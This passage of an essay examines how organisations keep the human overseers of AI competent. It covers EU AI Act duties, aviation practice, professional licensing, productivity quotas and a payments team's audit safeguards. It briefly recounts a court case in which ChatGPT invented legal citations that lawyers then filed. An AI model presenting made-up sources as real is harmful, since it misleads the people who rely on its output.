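Only Article 4 applies so far, and the EU has weakened it. Employers originally had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them to "take measures to support" its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty didn't suit every organization and particularly burdened smaller ones.

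National authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy*, but they may have little power to do so. Cabral (2025) noted before the amendment that the Act set no fine for breaking this article, though member states could add their own penalties. Even under the earlier, stricter wording, employers didn't have to measure what their staff knew, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*. An employer could probably comply by offering a decent course without checking what anyone learned.

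Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but cover only high-risk systems, which are far fewer. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide, lists eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, education and employment. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. In employment, high-risk uses include ranking job applicants and making decisions about terms of work, according to the European Commission's *Employment*. If the payments company were in the EU, its coding agent would probably fall under Article 4 alone, but an AI system that decided which engineers to promote could well be high-risk.

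The duties have a lot in common with airline practice. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system in a safe state. When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations using a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months.

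But the logs record what the AI did, not whether the overseer could have done the work. As Gan and Gan note, the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could cope without it. An employer whose overseers had forgotten how to do the job might be breaking Article 26, which requires them to have the necessary competence, but an authority would need to test the overseers to prove it.

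It isn't clear that authorities would enforce rules on AI assistants at work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector might check whether a named overseer has attended a course. In an experiment, the inspector might give that overseer 50 cases, some with wrong AI advice, and count the mistakes that get through. The FAA inspectors who listened for spoken callouts used a method much closer to the checklist, and they specialized in a single industry.

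The EU postponed both articles largely because the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. So for several years, many EU employers will have no binding rule on the competence of the people who oversee their AI.

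### Professions with a license to lose

Lawyers and doctors are more like pilots. They need a license, their professional rules require competence, and using AI doesn't excuse bad work. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers had looked for the cases and couldn't find them.

The judge was punishing bad work and the lawyers' failure to admit it, not a loss of skill. A lawyer whose AI-assisted filings were all correct, but who could no longer research a question without AI, would probably not be punished. Many doctors must complete continuing education, but course hours don't show that they can still make a diagnosis unaided.

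Still, a professional body can enforce rules even when managers would rather it didn't, a power that most employers' rules lack. A medical regulator could require doctors to read a set of scans without AI every year as a condition of practicing. The UK's regular tests for people who grade diabetic eye images show that something similar is feasible for a narrow task. However, no comparable body licenses most software engineers.

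### Whether practice survives a productivity target

Many employers, including GitLab, are instead telling staff to use AI, and some set quotas for it. These policies can put employees who practice without AI at a disadvantage, even though the policies don't forbid it.

How much practice time hurts an engineer's measured performance depends on what the employer counts. Each payments engineer spends between six and 12 hours a quarter on the team's exercises. At six changes a day, an engineer approves about 390 changes a quarter, so the exercises would displace five to nine of them, or roughly 1–2%. Managers could easily combine a practice rule with a target for finished work if they allowed for that time. A quota for AI use conflicts more with practice, because an hour without AI doesn't count toward the quota, however much the engineer learns from it.

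Pressure to raise output threatens monitoring much more than practice. Monitoring already takes about 14% of the team's time, and the same checks would take about 27% if managers doubled the number of changes. When the software company studied by He and colleagues set out to double its engineers' output, people ended up reviewing a much smaller share of the changes. The study covers one company and measured review rather than practice, but it suggests that checking declines when managers set a target for output and none for checking.

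Employers can drop such targets voluntarily, as Duolingo did, but they can also bring them back. An engineer deciding whether to spend Thursday morning on an exercise will pay attention to whatever counts in the next review.

### The case that only a regulator will do

Some people think practice rules will lapse unless somebody outside the company enforces them. Rudis notes that technology workers have no such outside body. Gan and Gan's economic model also supports the case for outside enforcement, because an employer in the model keeps much less skill when other people bear most of the harm from its errors. An internal policy doesn't change who bears that harm.

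The 2016 audit gives this view some support, since two of the nine airlines discouraged a practice that the FAA only recommended. But it also shows that having a regulator isn't enough. The FAA was one of the world's best-established safety agencies, and it still couldn't tell how often pilots flew by hand. The rules that worked better were specific and binding, such as the minimum number of recent landings, which can be checked in a logbook.

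The EU's experience also shows the risk of waiting for regulators, who can postpone or soften a rule when companies complain about the cost. A general duty to keep staff competent would probably be vulnerable to such complaints, because its benefits show up only when something fails.

### The case for insurers, clients and auditors

The other view is that employers don't need a regulator if somebody else with influence over them wants the rules kept. Clients can have a lot of influence. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require companies that handle card data to follow a shared security standard, and they enforce it mainly through contracts. One requirement is an annual test of the company's plan for responding to a security incident. The payments company can't easily ignore the standard, because it has no business without the card networks. The networks could ask for a similar annual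 exercise on double charges if they thought the problem was serious enough.

Insurers could also help enforce the rules by asking for the results of exercises that staff complete without AI before covering losses from AI errors. This idea is plausible but mostly theoretical, because insurers would want evidence that companies with practiced staff make fewer or smaller claims, and researchers haven't yet shown how much harm a given amount of practice prevents.

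Aviation's voluntary programs are the best precedent for incident reporting without compulsion. Airlines collect reports and flight data that the law doesn't require, and two of the nine in the audit had chosen to analyze their pilots' autopilot use. But these programs still depend partly on the regulator, because one reason pilots report their mistakes is that the FAA is more lenient with those who do. Leniency gives people little reason to report if nobody could punish them anyway. A software engineer would instead worry about the manager who writes their performance review, so confidentiality would have to protect the engineer from that manager.

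A company's internal auditors could start right away, without waiting for a law, by running Gan and Gan's tests, which use known errors. The weakness is that auditors work for the company too. ISACA's poll suggests that many employers don't consistently enforce even their rules on disclosing AI use, and disclosure is much easier to check than skill.

Private enforcement seems most likely to work where the people a mistake would harm can see what they are buying and can take their business elsewhere, as with card networks. Patients in an emergency room can do neither, so hospitals need an outside regulator much more.

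### Making the payments team's rules hard to skip

The payments company has no regulator for this, but it can still make its rules harder to waive quietly:

| Airline safeguard | What the company could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent practice | The scheduling software won't put an engineer on call without a passed exercise in the past 90 days | A manager could record a pass that didn't happen |
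| A required pilot monitoring | The deployment tool asks for the name of a free second engineer, and any override goes straight to internal audit | The named engineer may not watch |
| Confidential reports | Engineers tell someone outside their team about AI mistakes they missed | In a team of eight, colleagues may guess who reported |
| Flight-data analysis | An auditor compares the monitoring engineers' readings, with their recorded times, to the graph | It doesn't show whether they understood the readings |
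| Cockpit observers | The auditor sits in on one exercise and one ordinary hour of watching each quarter | People behave better with an observer present |

The auditor only needs to check a random sample of the about 195 payments changes the team makes each quarter. If engineers skipped the watch on one change in ten, an auditor who checked 20 changes would have nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one skipped watch. That should take about a day, and the engineers wouldn't know in advance which changes the auditor would pick.

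Under these arrangements, the manager with the Saturday sale could still deploy the change on Friday evening. Sometimes that would be the right decision, for example if the change fixed a fault that would ruin the sale. But the manager would have to give a reason, and an auditor would read it on Monday. The company should also tell the largest shops it serves how often managers override the rule, because its chief executive can order an auditor, but not a customer, to stop looking.
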